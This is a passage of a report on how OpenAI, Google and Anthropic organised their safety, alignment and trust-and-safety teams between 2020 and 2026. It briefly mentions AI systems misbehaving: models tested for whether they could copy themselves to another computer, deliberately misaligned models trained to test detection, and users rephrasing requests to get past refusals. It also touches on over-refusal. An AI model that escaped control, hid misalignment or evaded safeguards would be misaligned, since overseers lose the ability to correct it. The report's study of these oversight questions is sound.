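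The 95.4% figure may overstate disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measure it by low scores, which also count papers that simply do not mention the other field's concerns. A paper on teaching a robot to explore safely, for example, may have no reason to discuss discrimination. The study also does not compare these results with other neighbouring fields, which may ignore each other just as often. Under 1% of the papers were confrontational, and 26 of those 32 came from the ethics side. The study did not cover social media or online forums, where much of the quarrel took place.

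OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, so the later figures are not an independent test. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had called disengaged and may have missed some bridging papers. But even three times as many bridging papers would be only 5% of the total, so the broad result probably holds.

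The two fields nevertheless share many problems. Both study models that nobody can explain, poor benchmarks, undocumented training data, malicious use and weak governance, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to monitor a model's internal workings. The fields overlap most directly on human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences these should be. The fields had almost no contact on technical robustness. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed resistance to attacks, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

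Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint work on what safety tests can establish. Among papers from either field that fell outside the disengagement category, about three quarters dealt with the evidence behind safety claims. They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. At a company, the team that built such a filter could meet its target while undoing the fairness team's work, and neither team would notice unless someone tested for both effects. A second language model identified these themes in the papers, and nobody checked its work against an independent reading.

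### From papers to company teams

Neither study measured how teams work inside companies. Trust and safety teams and security teams are almost absent from both, because few moderators or security engineers publish at these conferences, and Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but pooled them with work from universities and nonprofits. Employers also influence what their researchers publish, as Gebru's dispute with Google showed, so a missing paper may reflect a manager's decision rather than a researcher's lack of interest.

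Co-authorship also doesn't reliably show who has authority inside a company. Co-authors may have no power to delay a product, and people can share a manager for years without writing a paper together. If a company merged its fairness and alignment groups and assigned them to build classifiers, the merger might not show up in published papers.

Publication data are more useful for describing the people companies can hire. Many recruits from the two fields will have published using different vocabularies, and few will have written about the other field's arguments. To find out whether putting them in one team helps, a researcher could compare whom one company's staff worked with before and after a reorganisation. That would require internal records as well as papers.

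## OpenAI, 2020 to 2025: one trust and safety team becomes three groups

At OpenAI, alignment researchers and trust and safety staff were working on the same model behaviour before any reorganisation put them together. This was because a training method the researchers had developed for their own purposes proved practical for making a commercial chatbot refuse harmful requests.

### How preference training became a safety feature

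Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In 2017 he and his colleagues used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with a list of similar requests. In January 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version trained on human preferences to follow instructions. Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind and led the alignment team, worked on InstructGPT and later on ChatGPT and GPT-4, OODA Loop reported.

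The training had four steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each new request, and contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. As in the robot experiment, a second model learned to predict people's choices. This reward model gave each answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.
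4. The language model practised on more requests, and the training pushed it towards answers with high scores. A penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1 made it harder to earn a high score with strange text that merely fooled the reward model.

These steps are not specific to safety. Whether the model will write a fraudulent email depends on which answers the contractors ranked higher. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and it acknowledged in its paper that the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. To get refusals, OpenAI had to decide which requests the model should turn down and reward it for doing so. A list of forbidden requests, with definitions and borderline cases, is a content policy, and trust and safety staff had been writing those since the early days of YouTube and Facebook.

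OpenAI automated part of the marking for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to label each answer as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for example), a reply containing forbidden material or a safe reply. Training then rewarded the model for properly refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything is useless. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor.

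OpenAI also ran moderation classifiers beside the chatbot. In August 2022 it gave developers a free tool that scored text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Developers could block any text that scored above a threshold they chose. OpenAI could update a classifier without retraining the chatbot, and could use it to find accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. If the chatbot refuses a question, the user can rephrase it and try again. A classifier can also misread a message, but it is a separate check, so a user who gets around the chatbot's refusal still has to pass it.

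The classifiers needed the same written policies and labelled examples as the refusals, and some of the same people worked on both. Lilian Weng and Sandhini Agarwal, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on the moderation tool, later ran safety teams or committees whose work extended to catastrophic risk. By August 2023 OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 itself as a moderator. The company thought the model could replace tens of thousands of people and be nearly as accurate, according to The Verge's *OpenAI wants GPT-4 to solve the content moderation dilemma*.

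One test of GPT-4 shows how the two kinds of work overlapped. Before the model's release, outside experts checked whether it could help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. OpenAI (2023) reported that GPT-4 was poor at finding targets but wrote realistic messages when given background on a victim. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and by expanding its monitoring for abuse. An alignment team could have proposed the first measure and a trust and safety team the second, but they had to agree on what counted as malicious. Both teams would want the same correction if the refusals also stopped a teacher from preparing a lesson on phishing.

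Preference training works only if people can tell which of two answers is better, a limit its own developers emphasised. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so preference training would not be enough for such systems. The technique had brought alignment research into the product, but alignment researchers now had a reason to set up a separate team because they expected it to fail on smarter systems.

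### Dave Willner leaves, and three teams follow

OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He joined Facebook's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and later worked at Airbnb, according to Stanford University's *Dave Willner*. He announced on 21 July 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI, citing the pressure of the job on his family life. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took direct charge of his team. OpenAI said it wanted a technically skilled leader to succeed him, according to The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*.

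OpenAI never filled Willner's post as head of trust and safety. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. In the following weeks the company quietly gave up its search for a replacement for Willner, according to The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*. Willner's old team had been responsible for preventing OpenAI's products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. The Verge's summary of the report, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), named three teams that replaced Willner's.

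| Team | Remit | Models it dealt with | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safe release and use of products, including misuse, privacy and false information | Those already on sale | Lilian Weng |
| Preparedness | Measuring, forecasting and guarding against catastrophic risk | The most advanced models in development | Aleksander Madry |
| Superalignment | Methods for controlling AI much smarter than people | Superintelligence, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |

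Calling this a split is slightly misleading, because Superalignment drew on the existing alignment team and Preparedness was new. OpenAI had announced Superalignment about two weeks before Willner left, and most of the alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI announced Preparedness in October. Safety Systems was the natural group to take over trust and safety's daily work. It also did technical work on the models, which fitted the kind of successor OpenAI had wanted for Willner.

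Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the arrangement to safety researchers that December. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed people who exploit OpenAI's systems at one end of a spectrum and "bad AIs doing bad things to people" at the other. Safety Systems dealt with the people, Superalignment with the AIs, and Preparedness with "bad people doing bad things with AI". The descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness are hard to tell apart. In practice the teams differed more in how severe a harm they dealt with and how advanced a model could cause it. Safety Systems would handle a user who asked ChatGPT for a fake news story, while Preparedness would ask whether the next model could run a persuasion campaign that changed an election.

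This division made one team responsible for catastrophic misuse, which no team had been when trust and safety handled abusive users and alignment handled the model. But responsibility for a danger that Preparedness found during development would pass to Safety Systems on the day of release, so each team had to understand the other's evidence. Some risks also involved more than one team from the start. Preparedness tested whether a model could copy itself to another computer, but research on why a model might try to was closer to Superalignment's job, and the security team had to stop it from succeeding.

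### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the teams would report dangers to the company's leaders. It defined catastrophic risk as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The Preparedness team rated each model, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

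Preparedness reported every month to a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Under the framework, leaders could also decide without the group, which could not "filibuster".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but objected that the process had no veto points. He wanted a risky release to require approval from Preparedness, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. He compared the process to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. Giving every group a veto could let one overcautious committee block a harmless product, but a company can usually recover from a delay. The board had the right to reverse decisions, but in December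 2023 this was hard to rely on because most of the directors who had just tried to remove the chief executive had lost their seats.

An earlier check had already failed, according to later court testimony. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reported.

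### Superalignment's 20%

Superalignment had the most ambitious goal of the three teams, which was to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problems. The team would use AI to help people judge work they could not check alone, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could catch them.

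This work needed computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or almost nothing until the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the team received the promised amount in full while the company's total capacity doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2.5% in three years.

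OpenAI did not deliver the promised compute by any reading of the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount in the quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra capacity between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported. A summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

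Kahn's sources had reason to be anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause and would fix it. The sources all described the shortage but disagreed about its cause. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. He did not return to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. That account is worse for the company, because it would mean that OpenAI failed to keep the promise even while its chief scientist was leading the team.

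The team did publish one well-known experiment, in December 2023. To simulate people supervising a system smarter than they are, the team trained a strong model on imperfect labels from a much weaker one. The strong model did better than the weak one, though not as well as it could with correct labels. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute prevented more ambitious work.

### May 2024: the resignations and the reply

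Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He also wrote that safety culture and processes "have taken a backseat to shiny products".

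OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and assigning them to other groups. The company said it had begun integrating their work more deeply into its research teams weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe.

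Superalignment also ran experiments on existing models, so that contrast is too simple. Superalignment's members and the company's leaders disagreed more about whether a team should have its own staff and compute for problems that the current product did not yet have.

There were reasonable arguments for the merger. Several safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The merger also offered the usual advantages of embedded staff, and separation had not protected the team's compute. But Leike and his colleagues could show that OpenAI had broken its promise because they had a separate team with a published budget. Once their work was part of general research, outsiders had no comparable figure to check.

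By the definitions used earlier, this was a dispersal, and many of the staff did not stay. In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left that year, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, all of whom had worked on the December experiment. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted its leaders. It covered people working on the safety of future, highly capable systems, but not everyone who handled misuse of ChatGPT.

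### The other safety leaders go

Ten days after Superalignment closed, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its four directors. According to OpenAI, the committee's technical members included the people then in charge of the company's safety work: Madry for Preparedness, Weng for Safety Systems, Matt Knight for security, and John Schulman, a co-founder who now led alignment. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman's position on the committee could draw scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. According to Engadget, Altman left the committee in September 2024, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair, and it gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. This power was closer to a veto than anything in the 2023 framework.

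However, the team leaders who had to supply the committee with evidence were leaving their posts. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Facebook's Responsible AI team, took over Preparedness, and Tejal Patwardhan managed its daily work. Schulman left for Anthropic in August. Weng left in November, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his work included alignment, rule-based rewards for training and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web.

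OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other departments. Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified that people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined OpenAI in 2021, but that it had since become more like a product company.

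According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Kolter later testified that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Technical research is easier to pass on than Brundage's job, because another research group can continue an experiment on supervising strong models, but a manager with a product to release is unlikely to volunteer that his company is unprepared.

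A month before Brundage left, Altman had created another, similarly broad role. As Murati and McGrew were leaving the company, he made Josh Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, head of Mission Alignment. Achiam was to work across the company to keep its decisions and culture true to its stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Despite its name, his team was not responsible for making models do what people intend. It could ask whether OpenAI was prepared, as AGI Readiness had, but it would depend on persuasion, much as the responsible AI staff of the 2010s had.

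### Preparedness without a head

Candela led Preparedness for less than a year. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on health care uses of AI. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared Preparedness's work, including evaluations and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal had chaired for two months, had taken over all safety governance. Its leadership would rotate every year to combine experience with fresh views. Rotation also makes it harder for a chair to build the kind of influence that Sutskever once used on Superalignment's behalf. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

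OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* on the same day that Obsolete asked about Candela. Company leaders could still approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, and the framework gave oversight to the board's committee. The limit on releases became more flexible, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided on the changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed an update but criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks such as biological engineering.

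The new version also removed persuasion from the list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by watching for violations after release. These are traditional trust and safety methods. In 2023, about 70% of entrants in a Preparedness competition to identify new dangers had emphasised AI's power to persuade, according to OpenAI. OpenAI may still have agreed with them, but it would now look for this harm among users after release instead of measuring the model's ability beforehand.

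Preparedness had no single head for the rest of the year. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for one.

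## Google, 2022 to 2026: responsibility teams move into the AI lab and out again

Google had more places than OpenAI to put responsibility teams. It had a research division, an AI lab with its own management, and a global affairs division that handled lobbying, compliance, and trust and safety. Between 2022 and 2026 it moved responsibility staff among all three, with few reported layoffs.

### Into the compliance office, 2022

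Google began 2022 with two main responsible AI groups. Marian Croak led the research group, which Google had brought together under her after Timnit Gebru's departure. Jen Gennai led Responsible Innovation, which reviewed planned products against the company's AI Principles. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that, by June 2022, some former members of Croak's group had seen little progress on its promised growth in staff and funding.

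The Responsible Innovation team grew in 2022, and Google moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gave the reason for the move as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The team's reviewers weighed benefits against harms, including the harm of withholding something useful, such as a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. LaMDA, a language model that Google was letting the public try in small experiments, went through eleven reviews.

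The reviews of Google's image generators, Imagen and Parti, show what the team could do. At first Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests, because of the risk of deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes. Employees were disappointed because other companies' tools could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people that were not photorealistic. Tests showed that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google did not release Imagen to the public that year.

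This went well beyond legal compliance, because no general law forbade a realistic picture of an invented person. But a compliance office mostly enforces existing rules, and Google was already fitting the team's risk assessments to forthcoming American and European regulation. The team's role resembled that of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which survived Microsoft's layoffs, but Google's team stayed together for little more than a year after the move.

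### Over 500 reviews, then a split

Generative AI brought the reviewers far more work. They completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Most of the reviews concerned putting generative models into products.

The reviewers also reconsidered photorealistic pictures of people. This time they weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to allow the pictures with strict testing and filters. Better filters may have justified the change, but commercial pressure may also have contributed. Fortune (2023) noted that workers had told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

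Meanwhile, Google was spreading responsibility work across the company. Its ordinary risk-management system began to handle the first check of AI products. A common policy, similar to one a trust and safety team might write, listed what no generative product should produce, including hate speech, spam and help with obtaining dangerous goods.

In January 2024 Google split its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people, moving 90% of them to trust and safety and leaving 10%, or about three people, where they were. Gennai and Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist in AI ethics, both left that month (Chen, 2024, *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*). According to BTW Media, a Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that bringing the work into an established trust and safety programme would strengthen and extend it, but he would not say who would handle future reviews. Digital Watch's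 *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that the changes left employees doubting that Google could keep its promises on responsible AI.

Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the staff stayed in the same division. But their new colleagues fought abuse of Google's services, which is a different job from judging whether Google should build something. Google's cloud division, for example, had turned down a credit-scoring product in 2019 even though nobody was planning to abuse it. Trust and safety staff are well placed to ask how people will misuse a product, but they have less practice objecting to its intended use. Hundreds of other Google employees worked on AI oversight in some form, but Responsible Innovation had been the most prominent team and was responsible for all the company's core services.

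### The Gemini pictures

In February 2024, users found that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The 2022 reviewers had identified the opposite fault, too many light-skinned people, and correcting it had apparently caused the new one.

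The Star reported that during the controversy Google cut fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250, while asking others in the group to stand by over a weekend to deal with Gemini's faulty output. The cuts were too small and came too late to explain the failure. The split of Responsible Innovation is not a convincing explanation either, because Google must have done much of the design and testing before January. The weekend duty better illustrates the reviewers' new surroundings, since trust and safety staff have to respond to emergencies, while reviews of products that don't exist yet are usually less urgent.

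### The researchers join DeepMind

Croak's responsible AI group stayed in Google Research when Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. A year later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved the responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, along with the remaining Google Research teams that built models. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that he wanted these researchers "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also confirmed that other responsibility teams had moved to central trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI.

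Moving the researchers made sense because during training they can respond to a model that favours one group by asking for different data, but after release they can usually only ask for a filter. In Google Research, they would have been studying models that another organisation built. Pichai said the changes would strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". But the changes also put researchers and reviewers in separate divisions, so researchers had to get any warning to trust and safety before a product launched.

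DeepMind already had its own councils for this work. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. DeepMind described this council's role as advising research and product teams, which is weaker than a veto. Co-founder Shane Legg led an AGI Safety Council that worked with the first council on extreme risks from future systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

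The alignment researchers formed a separate group called AGI Safety & Alignment. They studied how to supervise systems that outperform people and how to interpret a model's internal workings, and some tested models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) listed both misuse and alignment failures among the risks of future systems.

Much of the work on catastrophic misuse belonged to the responsibility staff. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)* to build tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and protections against them, and described both as crucial to decisions about releasing models. Reorganising the responsibility team therefore meant reorganising part of Google's work on catastrophic risk.

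Google's frontier safety framework, first published in May 2024, tied these tests to "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In July 2026 King said Google would not launch a model that was reaching such a level without suitable protections, and that this had not yet happened, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said Google ran its evaluations throughout development, which requires testers to have early access to new models.

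Working in the lab did not give safety staff control over how Google used its models. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, so the principles behind the council's reviews no longer ruled out these uses. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, argued internally against the company's position for months and resigned in June.

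### A new head of DeepMind, August 2026

By then Google was behind its rivals again. In April 2026 Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). The company then repeatedly missed its release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

On 5 August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gave up daily control of the lab and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said the change would free Hassabis to work on long-term questions about AGI. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams serving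 outside developers, but did not mention the responsibility staff.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. About three weeks later, news broke that Google was moving the responsibility team out of the lab.

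### Ninety people go to global affairs

Google planned to transfer the team of about 90 people to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Besides testing models for weapons risks, the team studied how people interact with chatbots and how this affects them psychologically. The transfer was part of a wider integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google. It is unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research in 2024, because DeepMind already had responsibility staff. The alignment researchers apparently stayed at DeepMind.

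Nearly everything public about the transfer comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Erin Woo. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) notes that Woo had seen the internal email announcing the transfer. The newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board. This reporting is good evidence that some staff objected, but it does not show how many of the 90 agreed with them.

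The staff feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and would no longer know which research questions to ask, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Suppose the developers connect a new model to software that searches biology papers and plans experiments. Testers who work beside them are likely to hear about it and test the two together. Testers in another division might test only the model, find it harmless and approve it, unaware that Google is about to release it with the software. A formal rule could require developers to report such changes, but someone would have to foresee which changes matter.

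The staff also said the move would compromise their independence. This objection is harder to assess because they were not fully independent in the laboratory, where they worked under the same leadership as the developers of a late and commercially important model. Leaving could make it easier for them to report bad news about Gemini, since Kavukcuoglu would no longer be in charge of both the product and the people testing it.

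But global affairs has its own interest in the results. It handles Google's lobbying, and a finding that Gemini helps people make weapons could give governments a reason to adopt rules that the lobbyists oppose. The researchers studying chatbots' psychological effects may be in a more awkward position, because the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, and evidence that it harmed some of them could immediately interest regulators and courts. As in Gebru's case, Google would decide whether the researchers could publish that evidence.

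DeepMind had already put some of these jobs under one executive, on a smaller scale. Tom Lue, its vice president for frontier AI global affairs, oversaw lawyers and public policy staff as well as teams for frontier AI safety and governance, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*.

Some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. This kept the team together, which OpenAI had not done with Superalignment. It also meant that the people most worried about losing access could not keep it by transferring.

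Google denied that the move would weaken its safety work. It told the Journal that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform the safety of models and products. This argument had some merit, because most of the old Responsible Innovation team had gone to trust and safety, which was then part of global affairs. People who test a model for weapons risks could learn from colleagues who see what users attempt, and both groups could agree on what counts as a dangerous request.

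### Opposite moves, similar reasons

| Date | Staff | Destination | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance office in global affairs | More centralised governance across all products |
| January 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation's 30 people | Trust and safety in global affairs | To strengthen and extend the work within an established programme |
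| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

Google favoured centralisation in 2022, January 2024 and 2026, but the April 2024 transfer was the exception. In his memo that month, Pichai argued for centralising reviewers within trust and safety and placing researchers near the models. These positions were consistent, because a reviewer can judge many products from a central office, while a researcher needs to know how a particular model is changing.

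In 2026 Google used the argument for centralisation to move people who tested models during development to another division, although its earlier argument for keeping teams close to developers applied most strongly to them. In its reply to the Journal, Google did not explain why that closeness now mattered less. Testing may have become routine enough for another division to run, or Google may have wanted a single set of standards as it put Gemini into more products. The transfer may also have been mainly a by-product of absorbing DeepMind's separate departments into the parent company.

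A wish for speed does not by itself explain why Google changed direction. Pichai had also presented the 2024 reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, but that one moved the researchers closer to the developers. OpenAI, under similar competitive pressure, did the opposite of Google in 2026 and put its safety teams under research.

Google could partly make up for the distance by giving the testers early versions of every model, telling them about new tools and letting them delay a release. Without early access, King's promise not to launch a dangerous model would be hard to keep, because Google might not learn that a model had reached a critical level until shortly before launch.

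## Anthropic, 2021 to 2026: trust and safety methods applied to catastrophic misuse

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led OpenAI's safety research. Anthropic took two years to release its first commercial model, so unlike Google and Facebook, it employed alignment researchers well before it had many customers to police.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's founding plan a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build powerful AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and rivals would copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in it. This is his own impression, but at least one practice did spread. Anthropic published a frontier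 safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. Governments were also asking for such policies by then, so the spread wasn't due to Anthropic's example alone.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it worked roughly as follows.

1. The company names a capability that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary protections. One such threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
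2. Specialists test each new model on substitutes for that ability, because nobody can let a volunteer build a weapon to see how much the model helps. They ask it technical questions, set it tasks such as planning how to acquire a virus, and have experts question it at length.
3. The company must show that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, it has to apply stronger protections, so doubt counts against the model.
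4. Stronger safeguards must make the released model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability.
5. Stronger security must protect the model's weights from most attackers.

A company needs more than one kind of team to meet these requirements. Security teams have to protect the weights, because classifiers can't stop someone who has stolen them from misusing the model. Trust and safety teams have to deal with paying customers who have bad intentions, since securing the weights doesn't stop them. Researchers have to find out what the model can do and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone also has to decide what a hospital or a biology student may still ask, much as responsible AI reviewers at Google weighed benefits and harms.

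### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first applied these stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to use them on its next, most advanced model regardless. It wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to spend some time fixing them.

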